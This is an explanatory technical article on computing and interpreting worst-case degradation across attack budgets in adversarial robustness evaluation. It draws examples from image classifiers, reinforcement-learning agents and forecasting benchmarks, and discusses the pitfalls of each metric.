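# Worst-case degradation across attack budgets: computing it, what it hides, and what to report with it

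## Attack budgets, scores and robustness curves

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to maintain its performance when someone deliberately alters its inputs or surroundings to make it fail. To measure it, evaluators score the system without an attack, then under attacks of increasing strength, and plot the scores as a curve. Worst-case degradation reduces that curve to one number, the largest loss of score at any attack strength above zero. It applies to anything with a score and an attacker, such as a classifier, a game-playing agent, or a team of agents of which an attacker controls a few. Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification, which is also the easiest setting in which to learn it.

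### One image and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, which an attacker computes in order to make a model get that input wrong. The standard example is a photograph of a panda. After the attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern, the model labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, as OpenAI describes the demonstration. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced it by attacking GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a one-step recipe that they named the fast gradient sign method:

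$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss, which training minimizes. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the loss. The method then moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The effects of these shifts add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$, so for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the change grows with the size of the image.

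The number $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget, the limit on what the attacker may do. Budgets for images are usually written as fractions of 255, such as 8/255, because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attack software clips perturbed images back into that range. Classifiers commonly work with the same values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step of the original scale is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The size of the change depends on the scale, so others can't reproduce a budget unless the input range is reported with $\varepsilon$. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 for the panda, which is nearly twice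 1/255, yet it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

Nor is it one without a norm, the rule that turns thousands of separate changes into a single size. Four are in common use:

- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value. The 8/255 above is an $\ell_\infty$ budget.
- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
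- $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of values changed, however large each change. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.)

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces a change with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.031, an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ size of about 96. The $\ell_2$ size is more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for this data set. But that budget permits a change of 0.5 to a single value, which is about sixteen times what an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so the loss of score under both norms has to be measured separately.

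The score is whatever performance measure is being tested, with higher values better, such as accuracy for a classifier, or success rate or total reward for an agent. The clean score is the score at budget zero. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, where higher values are worse for the model. For attacks that accept any wrong answer, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compute this rate only over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The accuracy under attack is then the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus this rate. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of one third has 60% accuracy under attack.

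### From robust accuracy to a curve

The score under attack that matters most for classifiers is robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the fraction of inputs on which the classifier predicts the correct class for every allowed perturbation. Write $B(x,\varepsilon)$ for the set of images within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ under the chosen norm, and let the test set hold $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Then

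$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \ \text{for every } x' \in B(x_i,\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The definition is strict. One bad point among all the images within reach is enough to count the input as lost.

Plotting $R(\varepsilon)$ against $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve. There is a second way to write it, and it makes the curve much easier to think about. For each image let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, with $r_i = 0$ if the classifier is wrong already. The image survives a budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when no successful perturbation fits inside that budget, which is to say when the smallest one is too big to fit. So, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it,

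$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i > \varepsilon\,].$$

The robustness curve shows, for each budget $\varepsilon$, the share of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation exceeds $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ it equals the clean accuracy, because it excludes only the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

In an invented test set of ten images, the smallest successful perturbations, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20. Nine of them exceed zero, so the clean accuracy is 90%. Three exceed 8, so the robust accuracy at 8/255 is 30%. Counting how many exceed each budget gives the whole robustness curve.

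### Attacks at a fixed budget and attacks that look for the smallest perturbation

Attack algorithms come in two designs, and they match the two formulas. A fixed-budget attack takes $\varepsilon$ as given and tries to do as much damage as possible within it:

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The workhorse here is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes a step that increases the loss, pulls the result back to the nearest permitted image if the step went outside the budget, and repeats. A minimum-perturbation attack turns the problem round. It asks for a wrong answer and makes the change as small as it can:

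$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \ne y.$$

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which Dong and colleagues include in their benchmark, work this way.

A minimum-perturbation attack returns a distance for each image, so an evaluator can build a curve from one run over the test set by sorting the distances and counting how many exceed each budget. A fixed-budget attack returns only success or failure at the $\varepsilon$ it was set to. To get a curve from it, the evaluator must run it again at every budget or, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests, run a binary search on each image for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. Dong and colleagues used binary search for their fixed-budget attacks.

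### Why every measured curve is too high

An attack that fails has not shown that no successful perturbation exists. It may have used a bad step size, or got stuck. In the same way, a minimum-perturbation attack returns some distance $d_i$ at which the classifier is wrong, and the true smallest distance $r_i$ can only be equal or less. Putting $d_i$ in place of $r_i$ in the formula counts some images as survivors that a better attacker would have broken. Suppose that in the invented test set an attack finds the right distance for eight images but reports 11 where the truth is 6, and 18 where it is 12:

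| Budget (units of 1/255) | True robust accuracy | Estimate from this attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 30% | 40% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% |

The estimated worst-case score is never lower than the true one. The clean score has no such error because measuring it needs no attack, so any error in the worst-case score makes the measured degradation too small by the same amount. At 8/255, the evaluator would report a drop of 50 points when the true drop is 60.

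Computing robust accuracy exactly for $\ell_p$ budgets is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general) even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues point out. Researchers can sometimes provide a certificate, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One model on the public leaderboard RobustBench has 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under attack, so the true value lies within a range of less than half a point. That model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Certified bounds are often far looser, particularly for models trained without certification, and most published figures are upper estimates with no certified lower bound.

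Croce and Hein (2020) show how large the error can get in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They re-attacked more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a standard set of attacks, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had claimed. A section below covers tests for whether an attack is strong enough.

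### Nested budgets

Everything within 4/255 of an image is also within 8/255 of it. Budgets with this property are nested: whatever the attacker may do at a smaller budget remains allowed at a larger one. It follows that the true worst-case curve can never rise. In general terms, let $A(b)$ be the set of attacks that budget $b$ permits. The worst-case score is

$$S(b) = \min_{a \in A(b)} \text{score}(a),$$

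and if $A(b_1)$ lies inside $A(b_2)$, the minimum over the larger set cannot be higher than the minimum over the smaller one, because every attack that achieved the smaller minimum is still available.

This depends on how the budget is worded, which is easy to get wrong outside image classification. A budget of "at most three compromised agents" includes every attack allowed under "at most two", because the attacker can choose to compromise only two. If the budgets are "exactly three" and "exactly two", they are not nested, and compromising three agents won't necessarily do more harm than compromising two. Budgets under different norms are also not nested, as the CIFAR-10 arithmetic above shows.

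A measured robustness curve cannot rise as the budget grows if it is built from the distances found by a minimum-perturbation attack, since an image counted as lost at 4/255 stays lost at 8/255. A curve built from separate fixed-budget runs can rise if the attack searches badly at the larger budget. When the budgets are nested, such a rise is always an artefact of the attack or of random variation between runs. Any perturbation that works at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the evaluator can count it there too.

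### Budget and effort

"Budget" has a second use in this literature that causes confusion. Croce and Hein call the number of iterations an attack may run its budget, and Scionis and colleagues use query budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. These budgets limit how hard the evaluator searches among the altered images that the perturbation budget allows. A PGD attack at 8/255 has the same perturbation budget whether it takes ten steps or a thousand.

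More attack effort lowers the estimated curve towards the true curve, which stays fixed. Effort is a poor measure of an attack's strength, though. Croce and Hein found that the loss under ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations, so the later steps of a long attack may achieve little. Dong and colleagues held effort constant when they traced accuracy against the perturbation budget in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020). According to the supplement, they used 20 iterations for each trial budget when the attacker knew the model's internals and 10 when the attack came from a substitute model.

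Effort belongs on the horizontal axis when the attacker faces a real limit on it. An outsider who can only send inputs to a deployed model and read the answers may face a cap on the number of queries, or on the number of attempts against a chatbot. Such a cap is an attack budget, and the evaluator should vary it. When effort is limited only by the evaluator's available computing resources, it is not an attack budget and should be as large as those resources allow.

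### Where the curve came from, and what leaderboards print

In February 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommended plotting accuracy against perturbation budget, out to the point where the attack succeeds on every input. Later that year, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer introduced the term "robustness curve" and a formal definition in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. Their curves rise because they plotted error, whereas most later authors plot accuracy. They argued that the choices of $\varepsilon$ and norm are both somewhat arbitrary, and showed that changing the norm can do more than rescale the budget axis. For a linear classifier, rescaling is the only effect. For a curved decision boundary, they constructed a set of points where the $\ell_2$ curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a single budget, while the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$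 curves climb in steps.

Dong and colleagues, also in 2019, used curves to compare 15 attacks on 16 models, some defended and some ordinary. For each pairing of attack and model, they plotted accuracy against perturbation budget and accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or queries. The second curve distinguishes a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations from one whose accuracy does so after ten, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

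Leaderboards instead score models at a fixed budget for each norm. By 2020, better attacks had broken so many published defences that researchers urgently needed a common test, and ranking models requires a single number for each. RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched that year, set the budgets at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. It uses AutoAttack, the set of attacks from Croce and Hein's paper: two improved versions of PGD, a minimum-perturbation attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't need access to the model's gradients. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. RobustBench accepts only models on which such standard attacks are informative, which excludes, for example, classifiers with random components.

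In late 2020, the RobustBench page gave one clean and one attacked accuracy per model. As of April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for 8/255 still gives clean accuracy, but it has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack, another for the best known robust accuracy (the lowest that any accepted attack has reached), and a flag for AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. One entry listed at 18.50% in 2020 now has a best known robust accuracy of 7.40%, and another has fallen from 71.28% to 64.20%. The top model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack, about 20 points lower.

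Each leaderboard table still uses a single budget. Critics have objected to the chosen value. For example, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so heavy that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects more generally to success rates at one fixed budget and prefers the robustness curve. That curve cannot be derived from the leaderboard. AutoAttack does not return the smallest perturbation for each image, so to get its curve for comparison, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets per model and join the points with straight lines.

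## How worst-case degradation is computed and what it hides

To compute worst-case degradation, an evaluator needs the clean score $S(0)$ and the score $S(b)$ at each budget $b$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{B}$ that leaves out zero. The change at a budget is $S(b) - S(0)$, which is negative when the attack does harm. Worst-case degradation, or $W$, is the most negative of these changes:

$$W = \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \big[S(b) - S(0)\big].$$

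If a system scores 90 without an attack and 88, 86, 84 and 40 at budgets 1 to 4, the changes are −2, −4, −6 and −50, so the worst-case degradation $W$ is −50. Because the clean score is the same at every budget, $W$ is simply the lowest score under attack minus the clean score. It has the same unit as the score, such as percentage points for accuracy or reward for a game-playing agent.

Worst-case degradation has no agreed definition. The closest published measures differ in their sign, in whether they divide by the clean score, and in what they take the worst case over. Two evaluators can therefore report different values for the same system, so the formula has to accompany the result.

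### The sign trap

Many authors record harm as a positive number. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines performance degradation as the difference between the clean and perturbed scores, so that a smaller value means a more robust model. In the example above, the drops on that convention are 2, 4, 6 and 50. The largest loss is now their maximum. Someone who takes the minimum, because the definition of $W$ has "min" in it, gets 2, which is the mildest loss. The two conventions are related by

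$$\min_{b}\big[S(b)-S(0)\big] = -\max_{b}\big[S(0)-S(b)\big].$$

This mistake is easy to make when code moves between projects, and hard to notice because a loss of 2 points looks like a good result rather than a bug. The direction also reverses for measures that rise under attack, such as mean squared error and attack success rate, so their worst case is the largest increase. Comparing the reported worst case with the change at the largest budget catches most of these mistakes, because a correct worst case can never be milder than the change at any single budget.

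### Why budget zero stays out

The change at budget zero is always zero, so if the set of budgets included it, the minimum could never be above zero. Usually that makes no difference, because at least one attack lowers the score. It matters when the score rises at every budget tested. If the changes are +3, +5 and +2, $W$ is +2, but adding budget zero would make it 0. A system whose score stays the same at one budget and falls at none would also get 0.

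An agent's score can rise under attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, under six attacks that distort what the agent observes. One agent, trained with a method called SA-PPO, earns 3518 without an attack and 3662 under the Critic attack. Two other agents also gain under Critic, one of them by 452. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for testing such agents, divides attacked performance by clean performance and explicitly allows for values above 1. An evaluator who ran only the Critic attack on the SA-PPO agent would get a $W$ of +144, but a stronger attack, PA-AD, lowers the same agent's score to 1286.

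A positive $W$ is therefore a warning about the measurement. When a budget is an upper limit, the attacker can always do nothing, so a true worst-case attacker can't leave the score above its clean value. Either the attack is weak, random variation between runs has raised the score, or the budget requires a change that happens to help. Clipping gains to zero hides this warning. *TESTNAV* (2026), a method that searches for combinations of perturbations that hurt a model, measures degradation as the clean score minus the perturbed score, or zero if that difference is negative. Gains matter little in a search for harm, but in an evaluation this formula has the same effect as including budget zero.

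### Four systems with the same result

The scores in this table are invented. Every system has a $W$ of −50.

| System | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | $W$ | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 40 | −50 | 56% |
| B | 90 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 40 | −50 | 56% |
| C | 90 | 40 | 85 | 84 | 83 | −50 | 56% |
| D | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | −50 | 83% |

System A's $W$ comes entirely from the measurement at budget 4. An operator who can keep attackers to budget 3, perhaps by capping the number of queries, loses at most six points. System B loses 48 points to the weakest attack and only two more after that, so a cap would be useless unless it stopped the attack altogether. The two systems need different defences, but an operator can't tell which one is needed from $W$ alone, because it is −50 for both.

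System C dips at budget 1 and then recovers. That recovery can be real only if the budgets are not nested.

System D starts lower and declines steadily to a sixth of its clean score. Its users then get 10 right answers in 100, while users of A and B still get 40. $W$ doesn't show how low each score falls because it is only the difference between two scores.

Reporting the budget at which the worst change occurred takes no extra work and helps a little. It distinguishes A, where that budget is 4, from C, where it is 1, but it doesn't distinguish A from D. For B the budget is 3, which makes the system seem to fail late even though it had already lost nearly everything at budget 1.

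### Absolute loss, relative loss and ratios of errors

The last column of the table divides the loss by the clean score. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark for scientific reasoning over images and text, uses this form for each kind of corruption:

$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a relative loss too, under the name "performance drop rate". To get the relative counterpart of $W$, the evaluator takes the largest such loss over the budgets. The worst budget stays the same, since every loss is divided by the same clean score, but the ranking of systems can change.

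If every wrong answer does the same harm, the absolute loss is the right measure, because the attack harms the operators of all four systems equally, with 50 extra failures in every 100 cases. The relative loss measures the share of a system's normal performance that the attacker can destroy. Neither measure gives the system's remaining score under attack.

The Hopper results show that this choice matters. The table below lists each method's lowest reward under any of the six attacks, all at one fixed budget, along with the two kinds of loss. PPO is the standard training method, and the others are variants designed to resist attacks.

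| Agent | Clean reward | Lowest under attack | Most harmful attack | Change | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3081 | 79 | SA-RL | −3002 | 97% |
| SA-PPO | 3518 | 1286 | PA-AD | −2232 | 63% |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3254 | 993 | SA-RL | −2261 | 69% |
| WocaR-PPO | 3629 | 1171 | RS | −2458 | 68% |
| CAR-PPO (SGLD) | 3566 | 1990 | RS | −1576 | 44% |

WocaR-PPO earns more than RADIAL-PPO both without an attack and in the worst case. Its absolute loss is still larger by 197, because it starts from a higher reward. Ranking the two by $W$ would therefore put RADIAL-PPO first, even though it earns less in both cases. Relative loss narrowly favors WocaR-PPO.

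Relative loss brings its own problem when the clean score is negative or close to zero, as rewards often are. If an agent's reward falls from −100 to −200, the formula above gives 1 − 2 = −1, which reads as a 100% gain. *WMAttack* (2026), which automates the search for attacks on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, uses

$$\frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{adv}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

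instead, where $J$ is the expected reward over an episode. The absolute value corrects the sign, so the same fall now counts as a loss of 0.99. The added 1 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the result depend on the unit of reward. A fall from 1 to 0 scores 0.5. Multiply all rewards by 1,000 and the same fall scores 0.999.

A third form divides the number of errors in the worst case by the number without an attack. System A goes from 10 errors in 100 cases to 60, six times as many, and the same holds for B and C. System D goes from 40 to 90, or 2.25 times as many. D is therefore the least robust of the four by relative loss of accuracy but the most robust by ratio of errors, and an author could fairly call either measure "relative degradation". The ratio rises more for a given number of extra errors when a system makes few errors without an attack.

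### Worst-scenario degradation in a forecasting benchmark

The published measure closest in name to $W$ is a ratio of errors. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models that predict a sensor system's future readings from the past 96 hours. The four data sets cover air pollution at a site in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, measurements from an electricity transformer (ETTh1), and the occupancy of Californian freeways as recorded by 862 sensors (Traffic). Each test injects one of eight simulated faults into the input. Four distort the recorded values (drift, attenuation, noise and spikes), two stretch or compress time, and two remove information (stuck sensors and missing data). The values to be predicted are unchanged, so any extra error comes from the fault.

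Each fault has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s = 1$, the noise fault adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 in standardised units, and the missing-data fault blanks out about half of the input window and fills the gap with the last reading. For most faults, a higher severity also affects more sensors, up to half of the eligible ones. The calculation then has three steps. For every test window, the evaluation draws a severity at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and measures the squared error of the forecast. Averaging over windows gives one error per fault, $\text{MSE}_p$, which is divided by the clean error $\text{MSE}_c$. The largest of the eight ratios is the worst-scenario degradation:

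$$\mathcal{D}_w = \max_{p} \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_c}.$$

A value of 1 means even the worst fault adds nothing to the error, and a value of 2 means the worst fault doubles it. The range nominally includes severity zero, but a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of hitting it.

$\mathcal{D}_w$ takes the worst case over kinds of fault and averages over severity, whereas $W$ takes the worst case over severity. Windmann and colleagues chose the average because a score at full severity alone would depend heavily on where they had set the upper end, and would miss differences in when a model starts to deteriorate. For example, systems A and B above both score 40 at budget 4, but their averages over the budgets differ. The benchmark's faults are also random rather than chosen by an attacker, so $\mathcal{D}_w$ is the worst of eight expected errors and gives little information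 about the most damaging fault that could occur at a given severity.

The main result is that a model with low error on clean data can still degrade sharply under faults. On Traffic, PatchTST is the most accurate model without faults, with an error of 0.453, but its worst fault multiplies that by 1.676, to 0.759. ModernTCN starts at 0.575 and degrades by a factor of only 1.265, to 0.728, so its worst-case error is lower than PatchTST's. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training, has the highest degradation factor on both Traffic (1.911) and ETTh1 (1.448).

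The same results also show that degradation is misleading on its own. On ETTh1, GRU, a recurrent network, has the lowest degradation, 1.064. Its clean error is 0.664, the highest of the seven models and slightly worse than that of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's readings (0.634). Under its worst fault, GRU's error rises to 0.707. DLinear, a simple linear model, degrades more, by a factor of 1.251, but its error under its own worst fault is only 0.548. The benchmark therefore reports clean error, worst-scenario degradation, and error under the worst fault together.

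Judging a defence also requires those three quantities. RevIN, which rescales each input window, lowered the clean error on ETTh1 and Traffic and raised the degradation. The lower clean error, which is the denominator, explains only part of that rise, because the average error under the worst fault also went up on all four data sets. None of the seven defences tested helped consistently. Adversarial training with PGD, for example, reduced degradation on the pollution and wind-turbine data but increased it on Traffic.

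### The worst of several attacks

In reinforcement learning, papers usually fix the budget and take the worst case over attacks. The lowest rewards in the Hopper table come from a column computed this way. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) takes the largest degradation across four attackers, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the minimum return across three families of attack. A single attack could miss the worst case, because the most harmful attack varies from agent to agent. Among the five agents above, each of three attacks is the most harmful for at least one. But finding the worst case takes a lot of computation, since some of these attackers have to be trained separately for each agent tested. For the eight methods that *A Unified and Constrained View* compares, the attacks took about 11,000 CPU-hours in a single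 environment. A worst case computed at only one budget also can't distinguish a system like A from one like B.

The minimum can be taken over attacks and budgets at once. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) did this for 16 defended image classifiers, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. A plain minimum over these 180 combinations would mostly reflect whichever attack is hardest for all the models, so they divided each model's accuracy by the best accuracy that any model could be trained to reach against that particular attack, then took the minimum of these ratios. For example, if the best model gets 5% under a very strong attack, a model with 4% scores 80 out of 100. The defences did reasonably well on average across the attacks, but in the worst case all 16 were worse than random guessing.

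*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) defines its "reliability gap" as the mean score in the static setting minus the score of the single worst run at the hardest level. The gap therefore combines the effect of the attack with chance variation between runs.

### The worst average or the average of the worst

A score such as accuracy is an average over inputs, so the worst case can be computed in two ways. One is to average over inputs for each attack and then take the lowest average. The other is to find the worst result for each input across attacks and then average those results. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives a minimal example with two images and two attacks. The first attack fools the model only on the first image, and the second only on the second image. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, so the worst average is 50%. An attacker who picks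 the better attack for each image fools the model both times, and the error rate is 100%.

In general, let $s_i(a)$ be the score on input $i$ under attack $a$. For any fixed attack, $s_i(a)$ is at least as high as the worst score on that input, $\min_{a'} s_i(a')$. Averaging over the $N$ inputs preserves this, and since it holds for every attack it holds for the most harmful one:

$$\min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a} s_i(a).$$

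The gap between the error rates of individual attacks and that of the combined attacker can approach 100 percentage points. If each of $n$ attacks breaks a different one of $n$ images, every attack has an error rate of $1/n$, while the combined attacker reaches 100%. Goodfellow calls the combination "attack bundling" and recommends reporting only its result when the purpose is to show that a defence is strong.

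It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also recommends the worst result per input, but notes that the worst single attack often comes very close to it. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that most earlier evaluations used only a few attack methods, and recommend using several types of attack and several loss functions. The accuracy of the adversarially trained models they tested dropped significantly under this more rigorous evaluation. The effect of bundling depends on how many inputs the strongest attack misses but the others break.

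The choice of measure should depend on what the attacker can do. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses an average over types of perturbation to show trade-offs between them, but calls an attacker who picks the worst perturbation for each input the more natural model for security. That attacker needs to try several attacks and see which one works, which anyone with a copy of the model can do offline. This is harder when the model's answers are randomized, when the operator bans accounts that appear to be probing, or when the attacker has little time between seeing an input and having to act. If the attacker must commit to one attack for all inputs, the lowest per-attack average is the right measure. *RobustART* (2021) combines the worst result per image with a coarse budget axis by computing it separately for attacks with small, middle and large budgets,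 which gives three points of a curve.

An average can also hide harm by offsetting losses with gains. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, an attack makes 12 correct ones wrong and 7 wrong ones correct. The score falls by only 5 points, though the attack broke 12 answers. The attack success rate in the biomedical study avoids this by counting only predictions that were correct before the perturbation. Taking the worst result per input also avoids it, if the attacker's options include leaving the input unchanged.

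### Worst-case performance at one budget

In image segmentation, a model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel, so a single image can be partly right. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, define worst-case performance for one image $X$ with correct labels $Y$ as

$$h_\varepsilon(X,Y) = \min_{\tilde X \in B(X,\varepsilon)} h\big(f(\tilde X), Y\big),$$

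where $h$ is any measure for which higher is better, such as the share of pixels classified correctly. This is a score and not a loss. It applies to one image and one budget, and subtracting the clean score of that image gives the change at the budget. Averaged over a test set, it is the average of each input's worst case.

Computing this minimum exactly is infeasible, but their method gives a lower bound. They build networks with a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, so moving the input by a distance $\delta$ moves the output by at most $L\delta$. The gap between the two highest class scores at a pixel gives a distance within which that pixel's class can't change. For $\ell_2$ budgets, the method sorts the pixels by this distance and counts them as lost, starting with the smallest, until the sum of their squared distances would exceed $\varepsilon^2$.

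An invented image has five pixels with distances 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, where the 0 marks a pixel that is already wrong. With a budget of 0.25, the squared distances of the wrong pixels can add up to at most 0.0625. The first three squares add up to 0.05, and the fourth would bring the total to 0.09. At most three pixels can therefore be wrong, so the worst-case accuracy is at least 40%. Since the clean accuracy is 80%, the loss is at most 40 points.

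Like other certificates, this limit can overstate the worst-case degradation, because it may allow for output changes that no permitted image can produce. Massena and colleagues can compute it in under a tenth of a second for 1024 × 1024-pixel street scenes, but only for networks built with the limit $L$.

### With a perfect attacker, only the largest budget counts

The permitted sets in the segmentation formula are nested, so if the attacker is truly worst-case, the minimum in $W$ is redundant because it always equals the value at the largest budget.

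To prove it, order the budgets as $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_k$. The true worst-case score can't rise from one nested budget to the next, as the previous section showed, so

$$S(b_1) \ge S(b_2) \ge \dots \ge S(b_k).$$

Subtracting $S(0)$ from every term leaves the order as it is. The smallest change is therefore the last one, and

$$W = S(b_k) - S(0).$$

The scores at smaller budgets do not affect $W$. Even if an evaluator measures twenty budgets, $W$ compares only the clean score with the score at the largest budget, and a single-budget leaderboard already reports both. For the top RobustBench model on CIFAR-10, these two scores give a $W$ of about −20 for any set of nested budgets that ends at 8/255, if the attack is strong enough. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark suite for image classifiers, criticises scores at one chosen distortion as "pointwise" and dependent on the classifier's error without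 an attack. Both objections apply fully to $W$ under the conditions of the proof.

For classifiers, the smallest successful perturbations $r_i$ show precisely what has gone. The robust accuracy at $b_k$ counts the inputs with $r_i > b_k$, and the clean accuracy counts those with $r_i > 0$. Their difference is

$$W = -\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i : 0 < r_i \le b_k\,\}\big|.$$

So $W$ is minus the share of inputs that the model gets right before the attack and that the attacker can break within the largest budget. In the previous section's invented test set of ten images, six have distances between 0 and 8/255 (1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6, in units of 1/255), so $W$ is −60 points at a largest budget of 8/255. If a better defence raised all six distances to 7/255, $W$ would still be −60 points, even though every attack of up to 6/255 would now fail on those images.

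The proof needs both conditions. If budgets aren't nested, as with "exactly two" and "exactly three" compromised agents, the lowest score may occur at any budget in the range, and taking the minimum over all budgets finds it. If budgets are nested but the attack is imperfect, taking the minimum can still reveal a larger loss than the one at the largest budget. System C's score changes by only −7 at budget 4, the largest, but it falls far more at budget 1, which shows that the attack at budget 4 missed something.

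### When the largest budget breaks every system

A different limit appears when the largest budget is too large. Suppose the score can't fall below zero, and the attack at budget $b_k$ drives every system to zero. No change can be more negative than $0 - S(0)$, and the change at $b_k$ is exactly that. Hence

$$W = -S(0).$$

If attacks reduce every system's score to zero, worst-case degradation $W$ is the clean score with a minus sign. A system that scores 95 without an attack has a $W$ of −95, and one that scores 70 has a $W$ of −70. The second looks 25 points more robust only because it scores lower without an attack. Ranking systems with different clean scores by $W$ therefore reverses their ranking by clean score. The same is true if the common floor is some value $c$ above zero, because $W$ is then $c - S(0)$. Relative loss doesn't help when the floor is zero, because it is 100% for every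 system.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve until the attack succeeds on every input. That full range is useful for checking the attack but wrong for computing $W$, because every model's accuracy is zero at the last budget and $W$ then contains no information about robustness.

The bias arises even without complete failure. A score that can't go below zero can fall by at most its clean value, which favors weak systems. System D had only 60 points to lose and lost 50 of them, while A could have lost 90. The RobustBench model mentioned earlier with 44.73% clean accuracy keeps 32.64% under attack, a change of about −12 points. By $W$ alone it beats the top model, which changes by −20, though the top model gets more than twice as many images right under attack. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "cat" has 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose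 ten classes are equally common. No attack on the image can change its answer, so its $W$ is zero, the best value possible against a true worst-case attacker.

### What speaks for the single number

Still, $W$ is easy to interpret. A value of −20 means that no tested attack lowered performance by more than 20 points, and a person responsible for the system can compare that loss with a limit without knowing how the budgets were spaced. An average change of −20 cannot be used this way, because it could include a loss of 60 points at some budget.

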